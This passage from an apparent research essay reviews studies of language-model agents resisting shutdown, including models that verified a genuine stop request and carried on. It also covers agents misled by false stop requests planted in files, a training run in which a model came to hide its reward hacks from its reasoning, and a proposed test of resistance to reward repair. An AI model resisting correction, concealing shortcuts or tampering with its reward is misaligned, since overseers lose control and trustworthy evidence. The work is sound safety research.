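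This explanation makes the behaviour less strange, but people who worry about resistance can accept it, because an agent that avoids shutdown to finish a task is doing what Clark's veto argument predicts. The results with clearer instructions show that these models gave more weight to an explicit order than to the task. Obeying the order is the kind of competing goal that Thorstad has in mind, but the models may still have had an incentive to continue. A thousand runs without a failure are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

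Obedience to a clear order also does not rule out an interest in reward. If graders have rewarded a model for following instructions, a model that seeks high scores has good reason to follow them. To separate these motives, an experimenter would have to make obedience conflict with a high score, which the mathematics test does not do.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter and colleagues' results that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were catastrophic:

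- The task involved no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from Grok 4.
- Better explanations removed the resistance in DeepMind's tests.

These are good reasons to be cautious about predicting catastrophe. The third slightly understates the other models' resistance, since GPT-5 and o3 also resisted in most runs when they had not been told not to. A user who forgets to include that instruction would be running them under the same condition.

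### Shutdown requests that an agent can check

A model may ignore a request to stop because it can't tell whether the sender is entitled to make it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this uncertainty in *ShutdownMod*. They cut off a recording of an AI agent at work, insert a shutdown request, and give the resulting conversation to the model under test. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check on whether the request carries a trusted operator's signature.

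One study tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repair problems), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations with software developers). Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

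The averages combine very different results. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on Terminal-Bench but 0.9 per cent on SWE-bench. On SWE-chat, four of the seven models complied every time.

In some cases, a model checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and carried on regardless. These cases make up 60.8 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In total, they were roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, or about 0.5 per cent. They are the clearest cases of resistance in the data, because doubt about the sender does not explain them.

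A separate model sorted the reasons that the agents gave for not complying. The main ones, as percentages of the failures in each collection, were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but picks "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
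| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

None of the reasons in this table resembles a wish to survive or to protect a reward, but the table omits some rarer reasons, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. The fourth row looks more like confusion about the available answers than resistance. In another case, Kimi K3 took a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

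The timing of the failures also suggests an interest in finishing the task. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. An agent that wants to finish gains most from continuing when little work remains, whereas a reward-seizing agent with a long horizon has about as much at stake at any point. Qwen showed the opposite trend on Terminal-Bench, where its failure rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent as the recordings went on, largely because it called the request suspicious less often.

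Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Stopping was then the wrong response. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Fails to stop, with check | Fails to stop, without check | Stops for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
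| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check, models that stop readily for genuine requests tend to stop for false ones too. Adding the check cut Fable 5's failure rate from 23 per cent to zero.

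Restoration needs such a check even more than shutdown does. Someone who wants to tamper with a reward can describe the change as a repair, so an agent that let anyone "restore" its reward would be easy to corrupt. An agent that stops people from changing its reward may be protecting the intended arrangement. An observer can call this resistance to restoration only if they know that the people were entitled to make the change and that the agent could tell they were.

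### Correcting a reward and losing sight of the problem

Developers routinely correct a model's reward during training, for instance by adding a penalty for behaviour they have come to dislike. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case from Google in which such a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

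Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

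If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop was in how often certain words appeared, and it greatly overstates the fall in mentioned hacks. It would have misled anyone who used those words to judge whether the penalty was working.

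In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause.

The outcome resembles what a reward-seizing agent would want, because people who cannot see a shortcut are less likely to correct the reward that encourages it. But the model need not have aimed to avoid correction. The penalty reduced the reward for certain words, so training weakened whatever produced them. This could happen even if the model had no idea that anyone reads its reasoning. The model also had no chance to accept or refuse the penalty, since the training algorithm changed its parameters regardless of what the model might have preferred.

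Researchers could test whether a model leaves out its shortcuts from habit or to avoid correction by changing whether it believes anyone can act on what it writes. A model that conceals shortcuts to avoid correction should be more open when it believes nobody can, while one that has lost the habit of mentioning them should stay silent whoever is reading. Google's figures do not show which of these would happen.

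For people trying to repair a reward, a model that conceals things out of habit may be nearly as troublesome as one that does so on purpose, because either way they lack the evidence they need. Not applying the penalty to a model's written reasoning should prevent the habit from forming, and Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalize that reasoning. But a model that conceals things on purpose would still have its reason to do so.

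### A direct test of restoration

No published experiment on language models appears to test what happens when people repair, in the middle of a task, a reward that an agent has tampered with. Anthropic's experiment includes the tampering but no repair, while the shutdown tests include a correction but no reward tampering. Hudson's fruit-picking agents come closer, since most of them accepted a new goal and kept running, but they were not language models and had not tampered with their reward.

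A test would need an agent that works for a score it can see, in an isolated environment where it can't cause harm. Tampering would have to make the score too high, and the agent would need enough information to know this. An authorized person would then announce a repair that the agent could verify. The experimenters would record whether the agent helps with the repair, allows it, obstructs it or misinforms the person. They would also keep watching afterward, because an agent that allows the repair and later restores the tampering has not accepted the correction.

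Obtaining the tampered state is hard. At the rate in Anthropic's experiment, collecting 200 cases of spontaneous tampering would take about 146,000 trials. Researchers could train or instruct a model to tamper, but this might also teach it to defend the result. They could instead use the method of Biyani and colleagues and start from a recording in which the tampering has already happened. The model might then attribute the tampering to someone else, but the test would still be informative, since an agent that wants the camera to read 1 should not care who put up the paper.

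The test would also have to separate the possible motives for resistance. Three versions of the repair would do much of this:

| Effect of the repair | Agent that wants the score | Agent that wants to finish the task | Agent that protects its goals from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the score and changes nothing else | Reason to resist | No reason | No reason |
| Interrupts the task but leaves the score alone | No reason | Reason to resist | No reason |
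| Restarts training that would change its goals | No reason | No reason | Reason to resist |

Each column assumes that the agent has only that motive, and the last row assumes that neither the score nor the present task suffers. A real model could have all three motives to different degrees, so comparing versions would matter more than any single rate. The mathematics tests are a reason to run each version both with and without an explicit instruction to accept repairs, because otherwise a model might refuse only because its instructions were unclear.

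Resistance in the first row would be the most direct evidence so far of an agent like the one in the argument. Acceptance would be harder to interpret because, as in the restoration game, an agent that wants the score may also have reasons to cooperate, especially if it recognizes the test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were much less likely to recognize tests as evaluations when the tests were built from real developers' conversations. A restoration test built from such conversations would give an agent less reason to behave well just for the test.
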